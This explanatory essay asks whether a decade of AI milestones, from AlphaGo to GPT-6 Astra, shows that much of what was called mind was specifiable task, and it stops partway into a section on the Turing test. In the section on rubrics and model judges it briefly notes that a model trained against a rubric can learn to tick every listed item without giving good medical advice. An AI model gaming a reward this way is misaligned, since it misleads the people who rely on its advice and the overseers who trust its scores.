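# Does the past decade of AI progress show that much of what counted as mind was specifiable task?

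## What are the two readings of the past decade of AI?

Between 2016 and 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) programs beat the best human Go players, passed for people in typed conversation, solved olympiad mathematics problems and worked out abstract puzzles. People had once taken each of these as a sign of a mind, and researchers and philosophers now disagree about what these successes show. Some conclude that the achievements needed less of a mind than people had supposed. Others reply that critics who say this after every success, and then name a new achievement that would really count, are giving up the case for a specifically human kind of understanding.

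In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored in the top tenth on a simulated version of the bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass before they can practise. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* groups the bar exam with chess as an "artificial" problem, the kind on which progress has often outrun expectations. It contrasts both with driving, where progress had kept falling short when the essay appeared. On that view, GPT-4's pass is mostly evidence about bar exams. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a November 2025 column by Deni Ellis Béchard, doesn't dispute the score either, but it draws the opposite lesson. Béchard counts the score among results that might have terrified people in the 1990s and now pass almost unremarked, because people raise the standard each time a machine meets it.

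### Terms

A task is work for which someone has set the start, the limits and the condition for success before anyone attempts it. A game of Go is a task, unlike bringing up a child, because the board starts empty, the rules limit the moves, and a count at the end settles who won. Work is specifiable if people can define it in advance with written steps, a test of success or a set of examples. A score is a measure of success that people can apply repeatedly, with little effort and without dispute. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A milestone is a publicly recognised achievement that people treated as a sign of progress toward machine intelligence.

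A score does not settle what a test measures. The psychologist Edwin Boring conceded this about the new intelligence tests in 1923, when he wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test." *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, quotes the line. Boring called this a narrow definition and defended it only as a starting point.

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2020) points to algorithms for search, optimisation and learning that once prompted headlines about machines overtaking humanity. They now run inside office software, games and cars, and hardly anyone calls them AI. The two readings are rival explanations of this change in how people talk.

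Most of the recent milestones belong to language models, programs that predict how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. Their builders begin with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, which turns each word into a list of numbers and computes from those lists which word is likely to come next. They run enormous quantities of text through the network, compare each prediction with the word that followed, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A component called attention lets the network weigh all the earlier words in a passage against one another. Nobody codes grammar rules or a catalogue of facts into the network. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) stress that language models use little of the parsers and logical forms that much late-twentieth-century AI research relied on. After this initial training,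 companies train the model further on examples of good answers and on problems with checkable solutions. To produce a reply, the software adds each predicted word to the text and runs the model again.

### The milestones

- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beats Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one.
- 2019: Language models pass 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
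- November 2020: DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of many proteins to near-laboratory accuracy.
- March 2023: GPT-4 scores in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam.
- December 2024: OpenAI's o3 solves most of the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a benchmark that the researcher François Chollet designed to measure learning rather than practised skill.
- March 2025: Judges in a Turing test, a typed conversation with a hidden partner, take GPT-4.5 for human 73% of the time, by Erika Johnson's account for the University of California San Diego.
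- July 2025: Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- September 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, with one harness (the software around a model during a test) and 62.7% with another, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

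### The task reading

On the task reading, machines reached these milestones because the milestones were specifiable tasks, so reaching them is not evidence that machines understand anything. Togelius, who works in the field, describes a cycle in which researchers pick a task that seems to need intelligence, build a system that does it, and pick another task once everyone concludes that the first never needed intelligence. He does not see this as much of a problem, because each round teaches people something about the tasks.

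That leaves open what becomes of the mind, and people who accept the task reading go two ways.

One reading is that mind lies elsewhere. On this view, chess and bar exams never needed a mind, and people use theirs only because they have nothing else to do the job with. When the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it did so largely by searching through huge numbers of positions, and few observers were inclined to credit it with thought. Anyone who takes this view has to say where mind does lie. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, by George Musser, includes two proposals from veterans of the field. Joscha Bach holds that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it does nothing he could not do himself more slowly and that it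 lacks a creative spark. Pothos and Widdows attribute the present limits of chatbots to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness. A system could meet one of these criteria while failing the others.

In the other version, the concept of mind shrinks, because much of what people called mind was itself task, in humans as well as in machines, and the machines have merely made this visible. The two versions differ on what it shows when a law graduate passes the bar exam. If mind lies elsewhere, the graduate may well be exercising an understanding that GPT-4 lacks, even though the exam cannot detect it. If the concept shrinks, the pass was weaker evidence of understanding than the examiners thought.

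*Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) comes close to the shrinking version by a different argument. It offers three explanations for why a long run of milestones convinced nobody that machines were intelligent: intelligence is unexpectedly easy to mimic, human egos are too fragile to grant it to a machine, or it always turns out to consist of search, statistics and pattern matching that don't look intelligent themselves. The essay endorses all three but leans toward the last. It also notes that the choice among them depends on how many advances one considers at once. A single advance tends to look like a trick, while dismissing the whole series looks like culpable moving of goalposts. This explains much of the talking past each other, since the task reading relies on individual achievements and the goalpost reading on the whole series.

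### The goalpost reading

The goalpost reading takes the critics' behaviour as its evidence. Its weaker version is inductive. A critic says that an achievement requires human understanding, and a machine then produces it. Either the machine understands or the achievement didn't require understanding. If the critic chooses the second answer every time, the critic has a poor record of naming requirements, and the next one deserves less confidence than the last. This version of the argument doesn't imply that any machine understands. In a Scientific American column, Béchard credits the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter with the diagnosis behind it, that people downgrade an ability to something mechanical once a machine has it, in order to preserve humanity's distinction.

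But changing a test is not always a retreat. Psychologists moved from Francis Galton's measures of sensory ability to tests of problem solving, and later built non-verbal tests because the verbal ones favoured people with a Western education. Pothos and Widdows compare this history with that of tests for machines. Nobody thinks the revisions to the human tests show that psychologists had nothing to measure.

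The stronger version adds that machines already understand. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks defended something close to it in *Nature* in February 2026. In Johnson's summary, they judge general intelligence by three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence: adequate conversation; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. They find that current language models meet the first two tiers, and that nobody asks more than this of a human being. On understanding, Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that we never look inside other people's heads to verify it but infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem solving, and that we should treat machines the same way.

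Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, offers an argument for the stronger version. He concedes in Musser's article that predicting the next word is as specifiable as work can be. But he thinks it is an unusual task, because doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and a system that has mastered it can then take on an open-ended range of requests. If he is right, the fact that a system was trained on a task doesn't show that it can only do tasks.

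The most common objection is that behaviour is not enough to show intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, points out that a large enough look-up table could in principle return the right reply to every typed question without being at all intelligent. He considers how a system produces its answers to be part of the evidence.

### Common ground

Human-specific understanding is a capacity that people have, that machines lack, and that certain achievements supposedly require. The mind-elsewhere version depends on such a capacity existing, at least for now, but the shrinking version and the goalpost reading do not. Someone who thinks that intelligence is made up of unintelligent parts can conclude, without assuming any such capacity, either that there was less intelligence than we believed or that a machine with suitable parts has it.

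The two versions still disagree about the bar exam. The shrinking version lowers our estimate of the graduate's intelligence to match the program's, while the stronger goalpost version raises our estimate of the program's to match the graduate's. Chen and his colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence, and they explicitly set aside the view that nobody has it. Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher in the Daily Nous discussion, calls this the important step. A holder of the shrinking version would resist it, and would add that the definition Chen's group starts from, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, already measures intelligence by tasks.

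The other difference concerns work that nobody has specified. The shrinking version says only that *much* of mind was task, so it allows that programs with perfect scores could do badly at work that isn't scored. Holders of the goalpost reading have less reason to expect programs to fail at such work, because they have seen programs pass many supposed limits before.

Some of the disagreement is about words. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that debates over whether AI systems understand often stem from different criteria for understanding more than from disagreement about the facts. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which attains comparable results. Chen and his colleagues claim that AI has human-level intelligence, while Maudlin is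 asking for something closer to human-like intelligence.

Whether a machine understands is a separate question from whether it is conscious. People in this debate mostly judge understanding by what a system can explain, infer and apply to a new kind of problem, while consciousness concerns whether the system feels anything. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who talk about general intelligence are really asking whether a machine has a soul, and *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) answers objections from subjective experience by separating the two questions. One can hold that machines understand but feel nothing. Anyone who argues that machines don't understand because they lack awareness needs a reason to think that understanding depends on it.

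### September 2026

The dispute sharpened when executives began to say that they had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that can handle a broad range of intellectual work instead of one speciality. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes it has reached AGI. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this reply as proof that the word had become a marketing term. OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials, as Business Standard noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days before the release, OpenAI's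 chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, had fewer reservations and posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* described the post as his second such declaration of the year. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes Marcus as saying, "Declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters." The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark on which Astra got its most striking score, praised the model but declined to call it AGI.

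Definitions of AGI existed, but they did not match. The Chinese commentator Hu Zhe, in Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), sets out four: OpenAI's in terms of economic value, Chollet's in terms of efficient learning, DeepMind's as a profile of cognitive abilities, and one from the AI company Anthropic in terms of faster research. For a while, money depended on one definition. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, and an October 2025 revision required an independent panel to verify any declaration. By the time of the Astra briefing, Brockman could say that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract. Each earlier milestone on the list had a condition of success that an outsider could check. AGI had none that the parties accepted, so nobody could show whether the declaration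 was true or false.

Hu argues that the disagreement is a sign that AGI has not arrived, since there would be nothing to argue about if machines had crossed the threshold. That inference fails if the goalpost reading is even partly right, because people who revise their criteria after each success would keep disagreeing whether or not machines had crossed the threshold.

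## What makes a task specifiable?

A task can be specified by written steps, by a test of success or by a set of examples, and each requires different knowledge. Someone who writes out the steps of long division has to know how to divide. The people who wrote the rules of chess defined checkmate exactly but had no method for forcing it. A publisher can collect ten thousand good translations even if none of its translators can explain what makes them good.

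People arguing about AI milestones can mean different things by "specifiable." A critic who says today that conversation was a specifiable task usually means that a machine could learn it from examples. In 1970, most listeners would have taken the claim to mean that somebody could write out the steps, and in that sense it would have been false.

### Writing the steps

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. Punched cards would direct the engine to perform arithmetic on stored numbers and to repeat a group of operations as often as needed. In Note G, Lovelace set out the operations for calculating one of the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that mathematicians use in many formulas. In the same note, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she denied that the engine could originate anything.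 "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform," she wrote. She thought it could arrange letters and other symbols as readily as numbers, but somebody had to work out the steps first.

For several decades AI researchers mostly stayed within Lovelace's limit. They wrote rules for manipulating symbols, an approach the philosopher John Haugeland named "good old-fashioned AI" in 1985. It worked well for logic and algebra, where the rules have no exceptions. Elsewhere, programmers kept finding exceptions. A programmer who writes that birds fly has to exclude penguins, then birds with broken wings, then birds in small cages, and never knows when the list is complete. Researchers call this the qualification problem.

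### Testing the result

People can specify a task they don't know how to do if they have a test of success. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of differential equations, which describe how quantities change. Solving dy/dx = 2y means finding a quantity whose rate of growth is always twice its size. Suppose a student guesses y = e^(2x). That quantity grows at the rate 2e^(2x), which is 2y, so the guess is right, however the student found it. Cook recalls the mathematician George Pólya's half-serious remark that the way to solve a differential equation is to look at it until the answer occurs to you. A won game of Go and a proof that a computer has checked line by line are also specified by a test of success.

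In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a July 2025 post, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists tasks that are much easier to check than to solve, such as Sudoku. By contrast, he notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and that testing a new diet would take years, though anyone can propose one in a sentence. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. A competition problem becomes trivial to mark once someone has written the answer key, as does a programming exercise once someone has written enough test cases. So how easy a task is to check depends partly on the task and partly on what preparation people have already done.

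### Polanyi's point

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi explained why written steps are so often incomplete: "We can know more than we can tell." People can recognise a friend's face among a thousand others but cannot say how they do it. In an earlier book, he worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright: for a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't help anyone to ride.

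This was a serious obstacle for programmers who depended on written steps, because they had to ask experts for rules the experts could not state. Tests and examples got round the problem. A collection of photographs labelled with names specifies face recognition well enough for a machine to learn it, although nobody can write down what the machine should look for. Polanyi's claim still holds, since engineers still can't write the steps and usually can't read them off the trained network either. But many people wrongly inferred from it that if nobody can state how to do something, nobody can build a machine that does it.

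### Learning from examples

Next-word prediction turns a stock of examples into a measure of success. Take the sentence "She put the kettle on to make some tea."

1. The software shows the network the sentence as far as "some" and hides the rest.
2. The network gives a probability to every word it might see next, perhaps 0.6 to "tea", 0.25 to "coffee" and very little to "gravel".
3. The software looks up the probability p that the network gave to the real next word and computes the loss, −ln p. For 0.6 the loss is about 0.5. If the network had given "tea" a probability of only 0.01, the loss would have been 4.6.
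4. The software calculates, for every adjustable number in the network, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers it.
5. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

The text contains its own answers, so nobody has to mark anything. People supply the text, most of which they wrote for other purposes, and choose the loss function and the network's design.

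The loss measures agreement with what people wrote, including their mistakes, so a network can score well by repeating a common error. The loss also doesn't specify what a network must compute to predict well, which leaves room for Agüera y Arcas's argument that prediction is an unusual task.

### Learning from a score

The later stage of training, on problems with checkable answers, is more recent and is usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Willison (2025), a software developer who reviews the field every year, traces its rise to OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and notes that nearly every other major laboratory followed.

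1. People assemble problems, each with an answer key or a program that can check an answer.
2. The model writes several attempts at one problem. The attempts differ because the software chooses each word partly at random.
3. The checker gives each attempt a reward, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The software compares each reward with the average for that problem. It adjusts the network so that attempts above the average become more probable and attempts below it less probable.
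5. It goes on to the next problem, and later returns to the same ones.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The change in the network's numbers θ is proportional to Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(aᵢ), where rᵢ is the reward for attempt aᵢ, r̄ is the average reward, and ∇ log p(aᵢ) is the direction to move θ to make that attempt more probable. The steps within an attempt are not rewarded separately, so if the model reaches the right answer after a detour, the detour becomes more probable too.

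If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A test of success is therefore not enough to train a model from scratch on hard problems. The model must already succeed occasionally, and it usually can because it has first learned from examples.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, says in *Verifiability* that this kind of practice requires a model to be able to start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and receive a reward automatically. In his review of 2025, quoted in Hsu (2025), he says that models trained this way began to break problems into smaller calculations and to go back and try again. He argues that earlier methods would have struggled to teach them this because nobody knew what the best reasoning steps for a language model would look like. If Karpathy is right, this training overcame more of Polanyi's obstacle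 than learning from examples could have, because people could neither describe the skill nor provide good examples of it.

AlphaGo combined all three ways of specifying a task. Its programmers wrote the rules of Go and a search procedure as explicit steps. They trained a network to imitate moves from human games, then improved it by having it play itself, with winning as the reward. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games and became a stronger player than AlphaGo.

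### The structuring that people do

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that people do the difficult part of the work and then overlook their own contribution. He lists seventeen things that people provide, including the training data, the design of the network, the way it represents words, the choice of problems, the measure of progress and the prompt. He lists only one that the machine provides, the adjustment of the network's parameters. He calls this reliance on people "anthropogenic debt" and thinks that no system can be generally intelligent until it no longer has any.

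His argument rests on a 1973 definition by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI. A well-structured problem has a definite test for a solution, a set of possible states from the starting point to the goal, and a set of permitted moves between them. Chess has all of these, but only after somebody has thought of representing a game as a tree of moves and replies. Climate change has none of them, and people disagree even on whether the problem is to remove carbon from the air or to emit less of it.

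Roitblat's best example is a set of visual puzzles called Bongard problems. Each shows six drawings that share some feature and six that lack it, and the solver has to say what the feature is. In 2018 a programmer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do a version of them. He first trained it on a million images built from 24 basic drawing units, and he replaced the open question with a choice between two pictures, one of which matched the first group. The network did passably, but on a classification problem that Kharagorgiev had made out of the original one, and Roitblat gives him most of the credit.

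Roitblat makes a similar complaint about a medical study that compared a language model's diagnoses with those of doctors, some of whom could use the model. The researchers spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model working alone, while the doctors wrote their own in a few minutes, so Roitblat concludes that the study compared prompts.

Much of this is right, and it supports the claim that people had structured the milestones before machines reached them, but it doesn't support as much as Roitblat wants. The seventeen-to-one count is misleading because the single item on the machine's side includes everything that distinguishes a trained network from a random one, and nobody could have written those parameter values by hand. A law student also gets the syllabus, textbooks, questions and marking scheme from other people, yet examiners give the student credit for the answers.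 Simon also took a different view of his own definition. In the 1973 paper, he called the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems vague and fluid, and he saw no reason to suppose that AI would need a new kind of technique to cross it.

Hackett argues in *The biggest mistake in AI research* that the human contribution to an AI system is its goal. A developer who sets a reward is like a farmer breeding pigs to be fat, and calling the resulting system intelligent is like calling the fattest pig the cleverest. For Hackett, a system has intelligence of its own only if it changes itself to protect goals that nobody else gave it. This is a clear version of the view that mind is something other than the performance of specified tasks, but it implies that a system could do all the intellectual work people do and still not have intelligence of its own, because someone else gave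 it its goals.

### Dreyfus's classification

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus tried to predict how far machines would get. He divided intelligent activity into four areas.

Associative activity, such as memory games and word-by-word translation with a dictionary, does not depend on meaning or situation. Simple formal activity, such as noughts and crosses and proofs by a mechanical procedure, is governed entirely by explicit rules that a computer can follow to the end. Complex formal activity, such as chess, Go and proving harder theorems, has equally exact rules but too many possibilities to work through, so a player needs some sense of which ones deserve attention. Nonformal activity, such as solving riddles, recognizing distorted patterns and translating ordinary language, depends on meanings and situations that nobody has made explicit.

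Dreyfus expected computers to manage the associative and simple formal areas and part of the complex formal one. His chart also listed the kind of program suited to each area, with "none" for nonformal activity.

Machine translation shows where Dreyfus's classification went wrong. He sorted activities by whether someone could write down the rules, and he was right that nobody could write them for translation. But he also predicted that no program could translate. In the same chart, he noted that people learn nonformal activities from clear examples, which turned out to be a way for machines to learn translation too. Anyone who now says that translation was a specifiable task all along has to explain why Dreyfus, who thought harder about the question than most, put it beyond the reach of any program.

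### Verifier's law

Karpathy says that in the 1980s, the best way to predict whether computers would take over a job was to ask whether somebody could write out its steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. He calls this specifiability, a narrower sense of the word than the one used here. Now, he says, the best predictor is whether a program can check the result. Computers improve quickly at checkable tasks, such as mathematics and code, and may surpass the best experts. For other tasks, developers depend on imitation or on the hope that skills will carry over from checkable work. As a result, according to Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, OpenAI's voice assistant fumbles very simple questions, while the company's best coding model can work for an hour and coherently restructure an entire code base.

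Wei calls his version of the same idea verifier's law. He claims that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability, in his account, has five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, a computer can check many at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions instead of merely passing or failing them. Finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller ones is a problem with all five properties, and Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests many solutions, has made progress on problems of this kind.

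Wei's main evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that machines have solved most of them so far. This evidence is subject to a selection effect, which he partly acknowledges when he says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers have tested machines on many easily checked tasks and few others, so we can't tell from their record how machines would have done on other tasks. The word "solvable" also makes the law hard to refute. If machines fail at some easily checked task for fifty years, a defender can say that it was never solvable.

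Checking a task's output can also be difficult in practice. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* describes the programmer Tim Bray reading an AI-generated biography of himself. Some of the errors were large, but many were so slight that only he would have noticed them. Every sentence was checkable in principle, but the checking depended on one busy person. The article concludes that verification may prove harder than training the models.

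### The argument, and the charge that it is empty

With these distinctions it is possible to state the task reading as an argument.

1. Before a machine reached each milestone, people had specified the work, by a test of success or a stock of examples if not by written steps.
2. Once people have specified work in one of these ways, engineers can often build a machine that does it, whether or not the machine understands anything.
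3. So a machine without understanding was about as likely to reach the milestones as a machine with it.
4. An achievement that is about equally likely either way is not evidence for either.
5. So the milestones are not evidence that machines understand.

The fourth step is ordinary probability. If machines that understood law and machines that didn't each had a 90% chance of passing the bar exam, a pass would leave the odds that a machine understood unchanged. If the chance for machines that didn't understand were 30%, a pass would triple those odds. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the move from the second step to the third, which people who think that machines already understand will reject. Training is a search among possible networks, and for some tasks the only networks that people could build and that would score well may be ones that understand. The look-up table that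 Maudlin mentioned, which goes back to a 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, is a counterexample in principle, but nobody could build one large enough for open conversation.

The first step has a different problem, which is that it may be impossible to disprove. Suppose that next year a machine runs a research group successfully. Somebody could then point out that research groups publish papers, that papers receive citations, and that thousands of earlier groups left records to imitate, and conclude that running a research group was a task all along. If people can stretch "specifiable" like this, no result could count against the first step, and the task reading is empty. Specification by examples is most open to this objection, because almost everything people do leaves some record.

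Hackett argues that a definition of a task is only a general description of what some system does, and that a chess computer and a grandmaster are playing different games whose inputs and outputs happen to match. If that were so, a suitable description would always be available once the system existed, and the charge would be very hard to answer. Hackett may be right about how each of them plays, but the rules of chess defined winning centuries before any chess program existed, and an arbiter applies the same rules to both players.

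### Criteria to apply beforehand

Answering the charge requires judging the work before a machine has done it, using features an opponent can check. Simon's definition, Karpathy's conditions and Wei's properties overlap a good deal, and together they give five criteria.

Success is agreed if competent people give the same verdict on the same result. Checking is easy if a person or program can reach that verdict in seconds, thousands of times, with few errors. The goal is given if whoever does the work doesn't have to choose it. Fletcher and Khan (2026) emphasise this condition in *Pathways to AGI*, arguing that benchmarks usually reward well-specified work, while human intelligence often shows most clearly when goals conflict, information is partial and nobody is sure which norms apply. The set of moves is closed if someone can list in advance what is allowed at each point. The horizon is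 short if the result follows soon enough for the learner to try again many times.

These criteria have to apply to the work as people encounter it. Otherwise Kharagorgiev's two-picture version would count as the Bongard problems, and any work would meet the criteria once someone had simplified it enough.

| Work | Agreed success | Cheap checking | Given goal | Closed moves | Short horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
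| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | Partly: clear errors, but no single best version | Partly: comparison with a reference version is quick but rough | Yes | No | Yes, for a page |
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Yes, once someone has stated the theorem | Partly: fixed rules, but unlimited new definitions | Varies |
| Running a research group | No | No | No | No | No |

Chess and formal proof, meaning proof in a language that a computer can check, roughly meet the criteria, as the task reading requires. Translation fails one criterion and only partly meets two others, yet machines do it well enough for everyday use. The criteria fit work that people specify by a test, whereas machines learned translation mainly from examples. Around 1990, researchers at IBM trained a translation program on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French.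 Specification by examples therefore needs its own criterion, that people have already left a large stock of finished work with each input next to its output. Anyone could have checked that for translation before 1990. Research groups leave papers, but they rarely record which projects the head turned down, or why, so the research-group row still reads "no" with the extra criterion added.

That keeps the task reading from being empty, but Wei and Karpathy drew up their lists in 2025, after machines had mastered chess and translation, so the rows for those tasks are explanations after the fact. The extra criterion looks even more ad hoc. Only the last row is a forecast. If a machine comes to run a research group, choosing the problems and dealing with the results for years, before anyone has found a way to score the work, the first step of the argument is false. If machines keep failing at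 this work while they master everything in the upper rows, the task reading gains support.

### Rubrics and model judges

The table may change, because developers have found a way to score work that previously had no score. An expert writes a rubric, which lists what a good answer to a particular request should contain or avoid and assigns points to each item. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might give five points for advice to call an ambulance, two for asking how long the pain has lasted, and minus eight for recommending a dangerous drug. A second language model, the judge, checks which items the answer satisfies. The software then uses the total points as the reward, just as it would use a 1 or a 0 from an answer key. Sometimes developers skip the rubric and have the judge pick the better of two answers.

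A rubric is an answer key for a question with no single right answer, and writing one is the kind of preparation that Wei describes. It makes checking easy and repeatable. But another doctor might weigh the items differently, so the result is open to dispute and falls short of a score in the full sense. Rubrics are also subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. Hackett gives the example of a hospital that is rewarded for shorter stays and starts sending patients home too early. A model trained against a rubric can likewise learn to mention everything on the list without giving good advice.

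Supporters of the task reading see this as an example of the process they describe, still under way. Medical advice had no scoring system until people broke it into items and assigned points to them, and a machine then got better at earning those points. The doctor who wrote the rubric did the part that required understanding medicine.

People who think critics keep moving the goalposts look instead at the model that grades the answers. A rubric item such as "responds to what is really worrying the patient" comes with no written steps for deciding whether an answer satisfies it. They argue that a model that applies the item as doctors would is exercising a kind of judgement that critics used to cite as impossible to specify. If critics reply that judging against a rubric is just a task, then in this view they have again dropped a requirement after a model met it.

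Both sides can say this about the same system because the work has two parts, deciding what matters and recognising it in a particular answer. For now an expert usually decides what matters, but a model could draft the rubric as well. If a model wrote a rubric for a kind of request that no expert had considered, and experts' independent judgments of the answers agreed with the resulting marks, Roitblat's list of human contributions would lose one of its most important entries, the measure of success.

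## Did people say in advance that these achievements required a mind?

Some people said so, and a few later retracted the claim, but the written record contains fewer clear retractions than the goalpost reading suggests. To show that someone moved the goalposts, one needs a dated statement that an achievement required a mind, and another statement by the same person after a machine had managed it. Togelius lists what people supposedly concluded from Deep Blue and AlphaGo, but he wrote the list in 2020 and calls it sarcastic, so it isn't evidence of what anyone said beforehand.

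A wrong forecast also doesn't show that the forecaster thought a task required a mind. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, but it took only nineteen. He could have made that forecast even if he believed Go required no mind.

### People who changed their own criterion

The clearest case is Douglas Hofstadter, who guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program might someday beat anyone at chess, but that it would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. It might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

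Deep Blue could only play chess. It examined about 200 million positions a second and rated them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. In February 1996 it won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. Hofstadter told the New York Times, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that Deep Blue could play chess without deep thought, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

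This was an unusually open retreat, since Hofstadter stated his old belief and explained what had changed his mind. He also knew the pattern he was following, because the same 1979 book includes a remark he credits to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In a 2023 interview he said that language models were making some of his core beliefs collapse and that he expected machines to eclipse people before long, so he doesn't seem to have been protecting human distinction at any cost.

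George Johnson, the science writer who quoted Hut in 1997, wrote in the same article that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. In April 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, he returned to the subject in the same newspaper under the headline "To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army". That looks like a retreat too, because any program that won at Go would have needed people to build it.

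Lee himself moved in the other direction. Before the match he expected to lose one game at most. In the second game AlphaGo played a move that, by its own network's estimate, a human had about a one in ten thousand chance of choosing. Lee later said that he had thought the program was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." He made this concession, which people in his position supposedly never make, even though he had more at stake than any commentator.

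### Chess, where different people disagreed

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon called chess the intellectual game par excellence. They wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Like Dreyfus after them, they reasoned that a good player must know which moves deserve attention. To find those moves, their own program proposed ones that served particular goals, such as keeping the king safe or controlling the centre. If a program had become champion that way, we would have learned something about how people choose moves, but Deep Blue relied far more on speed.

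Shaw died in 1991 and Newell in 1992, so neither saw the 1997 match. Simon did, but he had no criterion to withdraw, because he and Newell had announced in the late 1950s that there were already machines that could think, learn and create. They had also predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, so for Simon, Deep Blue confirmed what he had said, though three decades late.

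Other people played down the victory. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, complained in *Science* in 1997 that computer chess had turned into a sport, as if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. He had valued chess as a convenient subject for studying intelligence, as fruit flies are for studying heredity, and he objected that the builders had stopped using it that way. The 1958 paper and the 1997 comments came from people who wanted different things from chess, so the contrast between them doesn't show that the same people backed down.

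### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

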